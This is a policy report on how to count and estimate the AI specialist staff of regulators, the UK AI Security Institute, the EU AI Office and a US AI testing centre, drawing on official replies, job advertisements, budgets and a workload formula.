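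International comparisons of job advertisements are also less reliable than they appear. Because Green and Lamby had doubts about the data from some countries, they applied the American share of AI advertisements in each occupation to every country. Their ranking therefore shows only which countries have more people in AI-heavy occupations. The United States' tenth place, which ITIF treats as a cause for concern, does not show that American employers want AI skills less than others do. When Green and Lamby let the shares vary by country in a check on seven countries, the United States came first, with 0.72 percent of advertisements asking for AI skills. Finland, second in the main ranking, came last with 0.10 percent, though poor coverage of Finnish advertisements may partly explain this.

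Manipulation matters more if a legislature sets staffing targets. An agency told to employ 50 AI specialists could quickly reach the target by giving 50 data analysts a new role code. Finding 50 people who could satisfy an expert interviewer would be harder, so even a small random audit using such interviews would make cheating riskier.

CSET's two definitions fail the last criterion for opposite reasons. Gehlhaus and Mutis treat testing and evaluation as a stage of AI development, so their count should include evaluators, but it also includes 14 million other people. The 2026 definition probably leaves out government evaluators because they test finished models.

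CSET's technique might still work with a different definition of the relevant jobs. Its experts labelled 1,023 advertisements to train the software to recognise AI development jobs, and analysts could do the same for evaluation jobs. Federal agencies probably advertise too few evaluation jobs to provide enough examples, so the analysts would also need advertisements from AI companies and other governments.

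### Choosing a method

A count of whole occupations is enough for planning training. Advertisements are better for checking whether agencies are looking for more AI staff than last year. That comparison is fairly safe even with an imperfect word list, as long as the list and the way agencies write advertisements stay the same. Online profiles are the best of the three for learning where specialists come from and where they go when they leave. Work roles are the best choice for counting the people an agency employs to test AI, if someone audits a sample of the codes.

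Combining methods can make a list of names much more reliable. Suppose two methods each have 80 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity, and make their mistakes independently. A list of people flagged by both would contain about 4,800 of the government's AI workers and only about 220 of its other employees, so 96 percent of the names would be right, compared with 21 percent for either method alone. In practice the mistakes would overlap. For example, an IT manager who once bought a machine-learning product might mention it on a profile and also have a job whose advertisement mentioned it. Requiring both flags would also miss more than a third of the real AI workers.

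If overlooking qualified people is the greater worry, as it would be for a government looking for staff to lend to a new testing institute, it makes more sense to include everyone either method identifies and have experts check the names. At a body with only a few hundred employees, the experts could skip the search and interview everyone in a technical job.

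## What regulators report about their own staff

The simplest way to find out how many AI specialists a regulator has is to ask it. Its managers know what their staff do, so they don't have to infer it from occupation codes, job advertisements or online profiles. But they usually have to decide for themselves who counts as an AI specialist, and they may have reason to overstate the number to look ready for new powers, or understate it to support a request for a bigger budget.

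In 2023 the UK government chose to rely on existing regulators instead of creating a new one for AI, so ministers and Parliament needed to know whether those regulators could handle the work. Several regulators have answered publicly, but the question has been worded differently each time, and their answers have varied with the wording.

### A survey that did not ask for numbers

In July 2023 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethical standards, wrote to regulators to ask how they were adapting to AI. It published its letter and their replies in *AI and Public Standards*. One question was whether they had "access to sufficient advice and guidance on AI". A regulator with no specialists of its own could truthfully answer yes if it could get enough advice from outside.

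In its *Regulators Progress Update* (2023), the Advertising Standards Authority called itself "appropriately resourced" and described an in-house data science team whose software was processing more than 200,000 advertisements a month to find possible breaches of the rules. The team uses AI to regulate advertising, but the update does not give the team's size or indicate whether its members could examine an AI system that an advertiser had used.

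The Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers in England and Wales, also said yes, and had recruited two policy specialists in technology and innovation. But it added that it might not have enough AI expertise to meet a proposed legal duty to consider the government's AI principles in every regulatory action. Anyone counting only the yes and no answers would have missed this caveat. Two specialists may still have been a reasonable number at the time, since a survey of legal services had found that under 5 percent of providers used the kinds of technology most likely to include AI.

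The Care Quality Commission, which inspects health and care services, said that it and other regulators needed "significant investment in skills, expertise and methodology" to keep up, but it didn't say how many people that would require.

### What Ofcom told Parliament

Three months later, Dame Melanie Dawes, chief executive of the communications regulator Ofcom, told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that Ofcom had about 50 people with AI expertise (*Oral evidence*, 2023). The committee's chair, Greg Clark, asked whether that meant 50 people dedicated to AI. Dawes replied that the 50 worked on data science and machine learning, which included "some of the newer forms of AI".

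Ofcom had about 1,350 employees, so the group made up 3.7 percent of its staff. The number who worked on recent AI models was probably smaller. Dawes also mentioned a team of about 15 people working on large language models. Ofcom had started to build this team around five years earlier. Few organisations outside research were working on such models in 2018, so the team may well have started with other kinds of machine learning.

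Clark then asked how big the team should be. Dawes gave no figure but said the existing number was "enough for now", judging it against Ofcom's existing duties. She added that Ofcom would need new resources if the government wanted it to do more on AI. She said Ofcom had closely reviewed its online safety staffing, about 350 people, with the Treasury and its sponsoring department. She mentioned no similar scrutiny of the 50.

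A hearing like this is a weak audit because the committee had no personnel files to check the answer against. Even so, the committee needed only one follow-up question to learn that the figure of 50 AI staff counted people in a broader field.

### The 2024 request and the replies

In February 2024, UK ministers asked an initial group of regulators to publish updates on AI by 30 April. The group included the main digital regulators and those responsible for healthcare, finance, education and human rights (UK government, *Request for regulators to publish an update on their strategic approach*, 2024). Each had to explain its "current capability to address AI as compared with their assessment of requirements" (UK government, *Regulators’ strategic approaches to AI*, 2024).

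The request is well worded because it covers what a regulator needs as well as what it has. But the regulator supplies both answers, and the published summary of the request doesn't define an AI specialist or specify a unit for counting them. The UK government listed updates from 13 regulators and promised to review them as part of its wider work on AI regulation, but it didn't describe any check on the staff figures.

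Four of the replies show how differently regulators can answer. They came from Ofcom, which repeated its figures in a 2025 update; the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA 2024); the Financial Conduct Authority (*AI Update*); and the medicines regulator, the MHRA (*Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products*, 2024). The table also includes the figures from 2023 and two earlier ones for the CMA's data unit, from CMA (2019) and *The technology-led transformation of competition and consumer agencies* (about 2022).

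| Regulator | Date | Staff reported | Who they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar Standards Board | September 2023 | 2 | Policy specialists in technology and innovation |
| Ofcom | October 2023 | About 50 | People dedicated to data science and machine learning |
| Ofcom | 2024 and 2025 | About 60 | "AI experts", among more than 100 technology experts |
| CMA | May 2019 | 15 | Data scientists recruited for a new data unit |
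| CMA | About 2022 | Almost 50 | Everyone in the data unit, across several professions |
| CMA | April 2024 | Over 80 | Everyone in the data unit |
| CMA | April 2024 | About 70 | Everyone in the Digital Markets Unit |
| FCA | 2024 | Over 75 | Data scientists it had recruited |
| MHRA | April 2024 | About 3 FTE | Staff working on AI as a medical device |
| MHRA | April 2024 | About 15 FTE | Staff working mainly on the MHRA's own use of AI |

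These regulators mainly oversee the use of AI in their own sectors, and none of their figures shows how many staff could test a frontier model. Adding the figures to UK AISI's staff count therefore wouldn't give a national total of model evaluators.

Ofcom's count of AI specialists rose from 50 in October 2023 to 60 in its 2024 reply. The increase could come from hiring or, equally, from a change in definition. Dawes told the committee that the 50 excluded Ofcom's other technology experts, in fields such as computer vision. The 2024 reply gives computer vision as an example of Ofcom's experts' experience with AI tools, so the 60 may include people Dawes left out.

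The 2025 update gives the same two figures in nearly the same words. The count is undated, so readers can't tell whether Ofcom's team stayed the same size for a year or someone copied the earlier paragraph.

The CMA's figures for its data unit rise more than fivefold in five years, but the first counts only data scientists, while the last also includes engineers, technologists, behavioural scientists and digital forensics specialists. The CMA says that "a number of colleagues" in the unit know about AI, but doesn't give the number. It also planned to have about 200 people working on its new powers over digital markets by the time they came into force. The 200 would include staff from across the organisation, so adding them to the data unit's 80 could count some people twice.

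The FCA's figure counts data scientists recruited, but readers can easily take it for the number employed. In the foreword to its reply, the FCA mentions "the recruitment of over 75 data scientists" but doesn't say how many still worked there. In April 2024, someone seeking more detail through a freedom of information request to the FCA cited a House of Lords report as saying that the FCA *has* more than 75 data scientists.

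The request in the FCA's *Information on employment of data scientists* (2024) is also a good example of how to ask about technical staff. It defined a data scientist as someone who codes in a language such as Python or R "to analyse, model or present data", and asked how many staff did this, by department and by grade. The definition is too broad for finding people who understand machine learning, since it would include an economist who draws charts in R. But every department could apply it in roughly the same way, and another regulator could answer the same question.

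### Regulating AI and using it

The MHRA gave the most useful reply of the four because it split its staff by purpose. About three full-time equivalents worked on regulating AI as a medical device, such as software that helps to diagnose disease. About five times as many worked on the MHRA's own use of AI, such as checking applications for medicines licences. If it had reported only the total, it would have claimed about 18 AI staff.

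Neither number is very firm. The MHRA says that the 15 is approximate and that the work is "integrated with other work rather than dedicated only to AI", so someone had to estimate how much of each person's time to count. The three people on medical devices may be policy staff, since much of the work the MHRA describes is writing guidance and reforming regulations. The MHRA forecast that the three would become about 7.5 during 2024/25, with government money from the 2023 budget paying for two of the posts.

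The choice of unit can greatly change the staff count a regulator reports. Suppose a regulator has 40 analysts. Twelve work full time on overseeing AI, eight spend half their time on it, and the other 20 only build AI tools for the office. The regulator could truthfully report 40 people working with AI, 20 people involved in overseeing it, or 16 full-time equivalents (FTE) of oversight. If ministers asked only for "AI capability", it would be natural to report the figure of 40.

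Staff figures also leave out people whom a regulator can call on but doesn't employ. The CMA had appointed nine independent digital experts as advisers, and the MHRA had a group of outside experts on software and AI. Manufacturers must also have higher-risk medical devices assessed by separate approved bodies, so some of the checking takes place outside the MHRA.

Staff would be even harder to count if regulators shared specialists. In a 2022 study of regulators' common needs, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, proposed a shared hub of AI expertise. If four regulators each borrowed the same specialist for part of the year, a survey could count that person four times, or not at all.

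The technology trade association techUK took the 2024 replies as evidence of a shortage. It pointed to the MHRA's three FTE and wrote that the plans of the MHRA and the equality regulator showed "a desperate need for additional resources". It noted that the only new money was a £10 million government fund for regulators' AI capabilities, which would suit one-off projects but wouldn't raise their regular budgets. Split equally among the 13 regulators that replied, the fund would give each about £770,000. The MHRA's figure looks small, but techUK's members benefit when a regulator has enough staff to approve their products quickly.

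### The 2026 request

The next request left out the question about capability. On 28 January 2026, two cabinet ministers wrote to 19 regulators, asking each to publish a plan by May for enabling safe innovation with AI and to report on progress every year (Kendall and Kyle, *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*).

In the template letter, *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*, Kendall and Kyle (2026) suggest that the plans could cover guidance on how existing rules apply to AI, approval processes that can handle frequently updated products, access to data sets, and "sandboxes" in which companies can try out products under supervision. They say the annual reports should include "transparent metrics" on how regulation has enabled innovation and growth. They don't ask for anything about staff or skills.

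The regulators answered the question ministers had asked. Replying for the Bank of England in April, Breeden and Woods (2026) said ministers had requested a plan to help enable safe innovation. The data protection regulator described its own plans in similar terms (ICO, 2026).

Ofcom (2026) gives no headcount in the main text of its reply, after two years of reporting 100 technology experts and 60 AI experts. Instead, it describes what its specialists do. For example, they have a laboratory for testing online safety technology and ran an experiment that showed how far people could remove watermarks from images. This is better evidence of skill than the label "AI expert", but it doesn't show whether the team has grown since 2025. The new yearly reports won't show this either unless regulators volunteer the figures.

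### Routine staff statistics

Some regulators publish staff numbers every year, whether or not a minister requests them. The FCA's *OE-M10*, one of its regular performance measures, gives the number of full-time equivalent staff in each division on 31 March. The Data Technology and Innovation division had 528 in 2024, 588 in 2025 and 597 in 2026.

These figures have a fixed date and a stated unit, which the replies to ministers often lack. The technology division grew by 13 percent in two years, while Supervision, Policy and Competition, the largest division, grew by 20 percent. But the figures don't show whether the FCA has more people who understand AI. The technology division is about eight times as large as the group of data scientists the FCA had recruited, and the 69 extra FTE could be machine-learning engineers or IT support staff.

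By the same measure, voluntary turnover across the FCA was 6 percent in 2025/26, the lowest since the regulator began. A separate turnover rate for data scientists would be much more useful, because AI companies compete for them but not for most other FCA staff. The FCA could publish that rate by adding one row to an existing table.

### Counting hours instead of people

A regulator can avoid having to decide who is an AI specialist by recording how long its staff spend on AI work. Suppose its staff log 2,300 hours on a review of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products. To convert hours into staff, divide them by the hours that one full-time employee would have worked over the same period:

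FTE = hours logged / (weeks × hours in a full-time week)

Over ten 35-hour weeks, this gives 2,300 / (10 × 35), or 6.6 FTE. Allowing two hours a week for leave and training reduces the full-time week to 33 hours and raises the result to 7.0 FTE.

The FTE figure depends far more on the period chosen than on the length of the working week. The same hours would come to 3.3 FTE over 20 weeks, or 1.4 FTE over a full year, assuming a full-time employee works 46 weeks of 35 hours. A report that gave only "7 FTE" could suggest that the regulator had seven people working permanently on foundation models.

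A data unit of 80 people, about the size of the CMA's in 2024, would work some 26,000 hours in those ten weeks. Even if the unit supplied all 2,300 hours of the review, more than 90 percent of its time would go to other work. Hours therefore measure the effort that goes into frontier AI better than headcount does. They also include the work of lawyers and economists who work on AI outside technical teams.

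However, hours measure how much work a regulator has done, so a regulator with excellent specialists but no open AI case would log very few. Staff who fill in their timesheets at the end of the week may also guess. An hour from someone who can find a flaw in a model evaluation counts the same as an hour from someone taking minutes, though recording each person's profession alongside the project would help with this.

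Comparing hours over time will also get harder as regulators use more AI. Ofcom reported in 2025 that an AI translator for broadcast complaints had let it move seven full-time-equivalent staff to other priorities. If AI tools help staff read companies' safety documents faster, the hours logged could fall while the regulator reads just as much.

### The European Union's reporting duty

The EU has gone further than the UK by writing staffing requirements into law. Article 70 of the AI Act covers the national authorities that supervise most AI systems, while the EU AI Office handles general-purpose models. Each member state must give its authorities adequate money, technical resources and people, including enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, computing, data, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety, and the relevant standards and laws.

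Governments must also report to the European Commission on the authorities' funding and staff, and assess whether these are adequate. The first reports were due by 2 August 2025 and the next are due two years later. The Commission passes the information to a board of member states' representatives, which can discuss it and make recommendations.

Unlike the British requests, the reporting duty in Article 70 recurs, so it doesn't depend on what interests ministers in a given year. It also requires an explicit judgement about whether resources are adequate. But each government judges the resources it has itself provided. Article 70 doesn't set a minimum number of staff or a common way of counting them, and it doesn't require anyone to publish the reports.

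The list of expertise is also broad. An authority with 20 lawyers who specialise in fundamental rights and one with 20 machine-learning engineers could both report 20 expert staff. Each would lack expertise that the Act requires, but only a breakdown by field would show this.

The timing also limits what the first reports could show, because member states had to designate their authorities by the same date, 2 August 2025. A government that met both deadlines at the last minute would have been assessing the staff of bodies that had only just taken on the job. The 2027 reports should be more informative, because by then the authorities will have had time to recruit and learn what the work involves.

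### The precedent of data protection

European data protection law already had a similar requirement. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, obliges each country to give its data protection authority the people, technology and money it needs to do its job effectively, but doesn't make governments report regularly on whether they have done so.

In 2020 Brave, a company that makes a privacy-focused web browser, counted the technical specialists at Europe's data protection authorities. It argued that the authorities had too few to investigate large technology companies, and asked the European Commission to take action against 27 governments for failing to provide enough resources. Brave had an interest in the outcome, because it had complained to some of these authorities about the online advertising industry and wanted them to act. But it counted specialists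 separately from other staff, which official figures on total headcount don't do.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, later surveyed its members about their budgets and staff, and most said they didn't have enough. Their answers deserve some weight because they know their own backlogs, but would deserve more if the authorities risked anything by reporting a shortage or had to say which jobs they couldn't fill. An authority that lacks five lawyers would give the same answer as one that lacks five engineers, although only the second would struggle to analyze a company's software.

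## Staff numbers at AI safety institutes and the EU AI Office

Published staff figures conflict for both UK AISI and the EU AI Office, and CAISSI appears to have published none. All three bodies are small and work on little except AI, so they should find it easier to count their AI specialists than a regulator such as Ofcom, which has to pick them out of a much larger workforce.

The newest official total for UK AISI comes from a June 2026 job advertisement for a new head, AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, which gives approximately 200 staff, over 100 of them technical. The institute's website lists an annual budget of £66 million (AI Security Institute's *About*). At about the same time as the advertisement, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the EU AI Office had more than 140 staff, as Agence Europe reported. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission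 Expands Staffing* puts the two units closest to enforcement at 71 people in August. For CAISSI, only a budget is available, $10 million a year according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Figures for other countries are scarcer and older. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, covers the early budgets of several institutes. Dashes in the table mark missing figures.

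| Body | Legal powers over developers | Total staff | Technical staff | Budget | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | None when founded; tests models by agreement | About 200 (June 2026) | Over 100 (June 2026) | £66m a year | AI Security Institute |
| EU AI Office | Can demand information and access to models, and impose fines | More than 140 (about June 2026) | Most of the 40 or so in the safety unit | €46.5m to set up (2024) | Agence Europe; Centre for Future Generations |
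| CAISSI (US) | None; testing is voluntary | — | — | $10m a year (November 2026) | ABC News |
| Canada's institute | None (2024) | — | — | C$50m over five years from 2024 | Centre for Future Generations |
| Singapore's institute | None (2024) | — | — | S$50m grant to its parent centre (2022) | Centre for Future Generations |
| Japan's institute | None (2024) | — | — | Unclear (2024) | Centre for Future Generations |

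The EU AI Office needs lawyers and investigators to use its powers, so its total isn't directly comparable with that of a research institute.

### UK AISI's shrinking total

In August 2025, UK AISI said it had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. Taken at face value, the two sets of figures mean that the institute lost 50 people overall in ten months but gained at least ten technical staff. Technical staff would have risen from 36 percent of the total to at least half, while other staff would have fallen from 160 to under 100.

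That would be a drastic cut in policy and operations staff, but the advertisement describes an organisation entering its "next phase of growth". A change in who counts as staff may explain part of the fall. AI Security Institute's *Careers* shows that the institute also uses secondees, who are on loan from other employers, and people on consulting contracts. If the 250 included them and the 200 did not, there may have been little or no fall. It is also unclear whether either total is in full-time equivalents, which would matter for part-time secondees.

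The technical figure is probably more reliable. UK AISI doesn't define "technical staff", but it recruits for technical roles separately and gives those applicants one or two skills assessments, such as technical interviews and take-home coding tests. If the figure covers the people hired this way, most of them have shown some technical skill in an assessment. "Over 100" is still vague, and it doesn't show how many of them test models rather than do other research or build software.

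Official statistics don't show how many technical staff UK AISI had. It was part of the science department, whose monthly workforce data (DSIT, 2026) have no separate line for it and divide employees by grade, not profession. The department had 3,684 people on its payroll in April 2026, and UK AISI's 200 staff would have made up about 5 percent of them. The data also list 176 contingent workers, such as interim managers and specialist contractors, and 19 consultancy contracts.

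The institute has since changed departments, at least officially. In November 2026, its entry on the government's website, *AI Security Institute*, listed it under the Cabinet Office. At the end of that month, the institute's own web page for *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) still named the science department. When the payroll moves, the science department will appear to lose about 200 people and the Cabinet Office to gain them, even if nobody changes jobs.

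Budget figures can't replace a count of staff. Dividing the institute's annual budget of £66 million by 200 people gives £330,000 each, more than twice its top advertised technical salary. Much of the rest presumably pays for computing, research grants and other costs. In its 2025 spending review, the government pledged £240 million for the institute, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, or about three and a half years of funding at the current rate. It announced another £120 million in October 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The new money could pay for many more researchers, or it could go mostly to computing power.

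### How many people work at the EU AI Office

In February 2024, the European Commission planned to hire some 100 people for the EU AI Office with money from a reshuffled Digital Europe budget, and member states questioned the plan (Kroet, 2024, *Commission’s staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals*). By May, the plan was for the office to have more than 140 staff when it began work that June (Law Society of Ireland, 2024, *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140*).

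The office took about two years to reach that number. In autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer. If it had hired all 35 and nobody had left, it would have had at least 160. Virkkunen's figure of more than 140 in mid-2026 therefore suggests that the office didn't make all the planned hires or that many people left. The size of the shortfall is uncertain because her figure is only a minimum.

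The totals also include many people who don't supervise AI companies. In May 2026, the European Commission's *European AI Office* still gave the older figure of more than 125 staff and listed administrative assistants, lawyers, policy specialists and economists alongside technology specialists. Of the office's six units, one handles regulation and compliance and another handles AI safety. The other four cover robotics, innovation policy, AI for societal good, and health and life science. The health unit was not among the five units listed in Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024), so some of the growth since then may have gone to work unrelated to enforcement. An opinion piece in European Business Review complained that the staff were spread across such work as well as the AI Act.

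The regulation and safety units' 71 staff make up about half of the office, and 71 is probably the best figure for how many people work on enforcing the Act. The size of the safety unit is less clear. Virkkunen said it had over 40 staff, but The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put the unit that evaluates frontier models at 36 in late July. Several people may have left in the weeks between, the higher figure may include trainees or experts on loan from national governments, or the lower one may have been out of date.

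The difference matters little compared with the uncertainty about skills. The "majority" that Virkkunen said have technical backgrounds could be as few as 19 of 36 people or as many as about 40 of just over 40. UK AISI has 100 or more technical staff, so it could have from two and a half to more than five times as many as the safety unit. The regulation unit may have a few more.

When its enforcement powers began in August 2026, the EU AI Office was adding 38 people to start monitoring AI companies, according to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026). In its July call for applicants, the European Commission (2026) estimated that it would have about 40 jobs to fill over 2027, mainly in the regulation and safety units.

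McNeil's 38 posts and the 40 in the call could be the same, since the numbers are close, but McNeil describes an expansion already under way and the call is for the following year. If they are the same and nobody leaves, the two units will grow from 71 people to about 110 by the end of 2027. If the 38 are separate and had not yet joined when the Commission counted 71, the total would be nearly 150. The call covers technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals without dividing the 40 jobs among them, so it doesn't show how many recruits will be able to test a model.

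Some of the office's expertise comes from people it doesn't employ. It can consult a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which first met in summer 2026. It also uses external evaluators and gets support from the EU's cybersecurity agency. Counting the panel with the 71 staff would nearly double the apparent workforce, but an expert who advises the office a few days a year can't replace an employee who tests models every week.

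### CAISSI's missing headcount

CAISSI describes its teams as small but doesn't give their size. On its careers page, updated on 30 September 2026, it lists six:

- Agent Security looks for ways to hijack or misuse AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.
- Applied Systems measures how AI performs in real workplaces.
- Chem/Bio and Cyber each test for capabilities that could threaten national security.
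- Frontier Assessment tests general capabilities, including those of models that companies have not yet released.
- Partnerships manages agreements with companies and develops guidelines.

Nearly all of this is oversight work in the sense used here, so even a total headcount alone would be more informative for CAISSI than for the EU AI Office. That total could still miss some contributors, because Applied Systems takes part in a research associateship program run through the National Academies, and its associates may not be counted as employees.

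CAISI's $10 million budget gives a rough guide to its staff numbers. If it spent the whole budget on staff at $200,000 a year each, including benefits, it could employ 50 people. At UK AISI's ratio of budget to staff, about $440,000 per person at October's exchange rate, it would have 23. Neither figure is reliable, because NIST, CAISI's parent agency, may pay some of its costs or lend it staff. But CAISI is unlikely to have close to the 100 technical staff of UK AISI, whose budget is eight or nine times as large.

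### Departures and vacancies at the top

A headcount also doesn't show whether a body has someone to lead it. In April 2026, CAISI's new director lost the job within days, ABC News reported. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department official described his appointment as interim from the outset, and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. In November the post still had no permanent holder, and Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, was doing both jobs.

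Some of CAISSI's senior staff may also no longer work for the Commerce Department in practice. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays an October report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the Commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to co-manage CAISSI. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

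An informal change of this kind would not appear in personnel data if the three stayed on the Commerce payroll. A formal transfer would cut CAISSI's headcount by three, possibly more than a tenth of its staff, even if they kept doing the same work. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute CAISSI's findings, while others argue that closer ties could bring it more prominence and money. Experts inside government can use their skills only as far as their superiors allow, and a staff count can't show which side is right.

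UK AISI's leadership changed almost as quickly. In June 2026, Adam Beaumont was interim director, Jade Leung was chief technology officer and Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist. Leung became vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By late November, the careers page described Irving as a former chief scientist, and Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were signing letters as directors. The figure of "over 100 technical staff" could have been accurate throughout these changes. UK AISI expects its new director to stay for three years, but this isn't binding, according to the job advertisement.

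For well over a year, the EU AI Office had more than 100 staff but no chief scientific adviser to guide its evaluations of models. That post and the head of the safety unit were both vacant when the office opened in June 2024. Both were still vacant in autumn 2025, although applications for the adviser's job had closed in December 2024. By August 2026, the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as adviser.

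None of the three bodies appears to publish departure figures, which would help show whether a team is stable or keeps replacing experienced people with new recruits.

### Testing the indirect methods on these bodies

An outsider's estimate based on job advertisements can be checked against UK AISI's figures. On 23 November 2026, the institute's careers page had no open technical roles, though it did list a workplace technology engineer to help run the institute's own systems. A search for technical job titles might well have counted that engineer and would have missed all 100 or more technical staff. Two months earlier, the same search would have found a vacancy for researchers to attack the safeguards of frontier models.

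The result for CAISSI is even less useful. At the end of September, each of its six teams was "not hiring at this time". NSF's formula uses the share of job advertisements that mention AI, which is undefined when there are no advertisements. An analyst could use the share for the whole Commerce Department instead, but that would treat a centre full of AI specialists like the rest of a department that mostly does other work.

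NSF's assumption of about one job per advertisement doesn't hold for the EU AI Office, because the Commission's July call covers about 40 jobs. Splitting those jobs equally among the call's four profiles, as NSF did with occupations, would give about ten technology specialists, but that figure has no basis in the Commission's plans.

Pay data alone aren't enough to work out how many evaluators UK AISI employs, even though it pays its technical staff an unusually large allowance on top of a civil service salary. At the rates it advertised in September 2026, 100 technical staff would receive between about £210,000 and £590,000 a month in allowances. The science department, which includes UK AISI, paid £1.6 million in allowances in April, or about £430 per employee. That was more than twice as much per head as at the Met Office, which is also part of the department. UK AISI could account for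 some of the difference, but other digital specialists in the department probably receive allowances too, and an analyst would need to know how much they get to isolate UK AISI's share.

Descriptions of teams are more useful than any of these. CAISSI's careers page shows that it has people working on biological and cyber risks, which an occupation code would not show. The institute could add the number of people in each team in one line.

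### Pay, nationality rules and hiring speed

The British and European bodies recruit from some of the same pool, but under very different rules.

UK AISI offers most technical recruits between £65,000 and £145,000, according to *Misuse Red Team*, its September advertisement for people to attack safeguards. Much of this pay is an allowance added to the base salary. At the lowest level, the base salary is £39,850 and the allowance is at least £25,150. At the highest level, the allowance is almost half of the total. The job is outside the civil service's usual pay framework for digital staff. A top researcher can earn more than the institute's director, whose advertised salary starts at £100,000.

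The EU AI Office's advertised salaries in 2025 ran from about $55,000 to $120,000. The British institute's range is about $87,000 to $195,000 at October 2026 exchange rates, though the difference in take-home pay is smaller because EU staff pay very little tax. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that the EU's rigid pay scales leave little flexibility to attract people from companies. Both bodies pay far less than the leading AI companies, where technical staff can easily earn more than a million dollars a year.

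Nationality rules probably restrict the EU's hiring more than pay does. Its staff must be EU citizens, and there is political pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, though Baneth doubts that any written rule requires it. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, called the pool of European AI talent "very small" and said that many of its members move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor visas. Its other staff must meet the stricter civil service rules, which favour British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens and people with settled status.

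Security vetting makes the British rules tighter in practice. The advertisement for the misuse team includes a "strong preference" for people eligible for a counter-terrorism check, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK, so an engineer newly arrived from San Francisco would usually not qualify. The highest level of clearance usually requires ten years of residence, though not every job needs it. CAISI requires all employees to be US citizens and expects them to work in person, in Washington or San Francisco.

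Hiring at the EU AI Office takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI safety rules and funds Transformer's publisher. The July 2026 call is consistent with his account, since it sought applicants for jobs opening during 2027. UK AISI's process may not be light either, since technical applicants can face six stages, from an initial assessment to an interview with senior leaders. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, attributes the institute's speed to a design that freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy.

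The early record supports Hogarth to some extent. The Centre for Future Generations compared each body's progress after its senior leadership was announced. By day 81, the British body had recruited people with a combined 50 years of experience at frontier AI companies. By day 74, the American one had a head of AI safety. More than 104 days after its launch, the EU AI Office still had no head for its safety unit. Combined years of experience can make a small team look larger, though, because ten researchers with five years each give the same total as 50 with one.

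Funding could explain much of the same gap. UK AISI began with £100 million, more than twice the EU AI Office's initial budget, and didn't have to spend any of it on enforcing a law. To tell whether pay, nationality or procedure holds back recruitment, an outsider would need to know how many funded posts each body has, how many suitable people apply, and how many turn down an offer or give up waiting. For example, if the EU AI Office had 30 funded technical posts and 20 suitable applicants who all accepted, higher salaries for those 20 would fill fewer posts than opening the jobs to other nationalities.

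## Estimates of how many staff are needed

UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and the EU AI Office's safety unit has about 40 people. Whether that is enough depends on how many models each body has to examine, how many incidents it has to investigate and how thoroughly it does both. Legislators and campaigners have rarely estimated staffing needs from this workload. Most have pointed to the size of another agency or proposed a round number.

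### Calculating staff from workload

The most direct method is to list the tasks, estimate the hours each takes in a year, and divide the total by the hours one person can give to them:

staff needed = Σ (n × h) / H

Here n is the number of times a year that staff do a task, h is the hours it takes each time, and H is one person's productive hours in a year. A full-time employee who works 35 hours a week for 46 weeks is at work for 1,610 hours a year. If meetings, training and recruitment take up 210 of those hours, H is 1,400.

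The table applies the formula to an imaginary unit that supervises frontier AI developers. All the figures are illustrative.

| Task | Times a year | Hours each time | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a developer's safety report on a new model | 30 | 120 | 3,600 |
| Evaluating a model | 10 | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| Investigating a serious incident | 12 | 300 | 3,600 |
| Requesting information and checking the answer | 40 | 40 | 1,600 |
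| Pursuing a formal enforcement case | 2 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Writing guidance and standards | 1 | 5,200 | 5,200 |
| Total | | | 35,000 |

Dividing 35,000 hours by 1,400 hours per person gives 25 people. This figure is less precise than it looks, because errors in frequency and in hours multiply. The unit needs 56 people if the true figures in both columns are 50 percent higher, and 12 if they are 30 percent lower. Evaluations account for more than 40 percent of the hours, so measuring how long a real one takes would improve the estimate most.

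An annual total also doesn't show peaks in demand. The ten evaluations need about 11 people if the work is spread evenly over a year. But if four developers release models in the same month and the unit has four weeks to test them all, it has 6,000 hours of work to do. One person has about 120 productive hours in four weeks, so the unit would need 50 evaluators. A government is unlikely to employ that many people for one busy month, so the staffing estimate depends on whether it chooses to delay some tests, shorten them or pay contractors.

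Specialists also cannot easily cover for each other. The European Commission's guidance names four systemic risks from advanced models: biological attacks, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. A unit that wants two specialists for each risk, so that work continues when one resigns, needs eight people even if the biology tests take only 500 hours a year.

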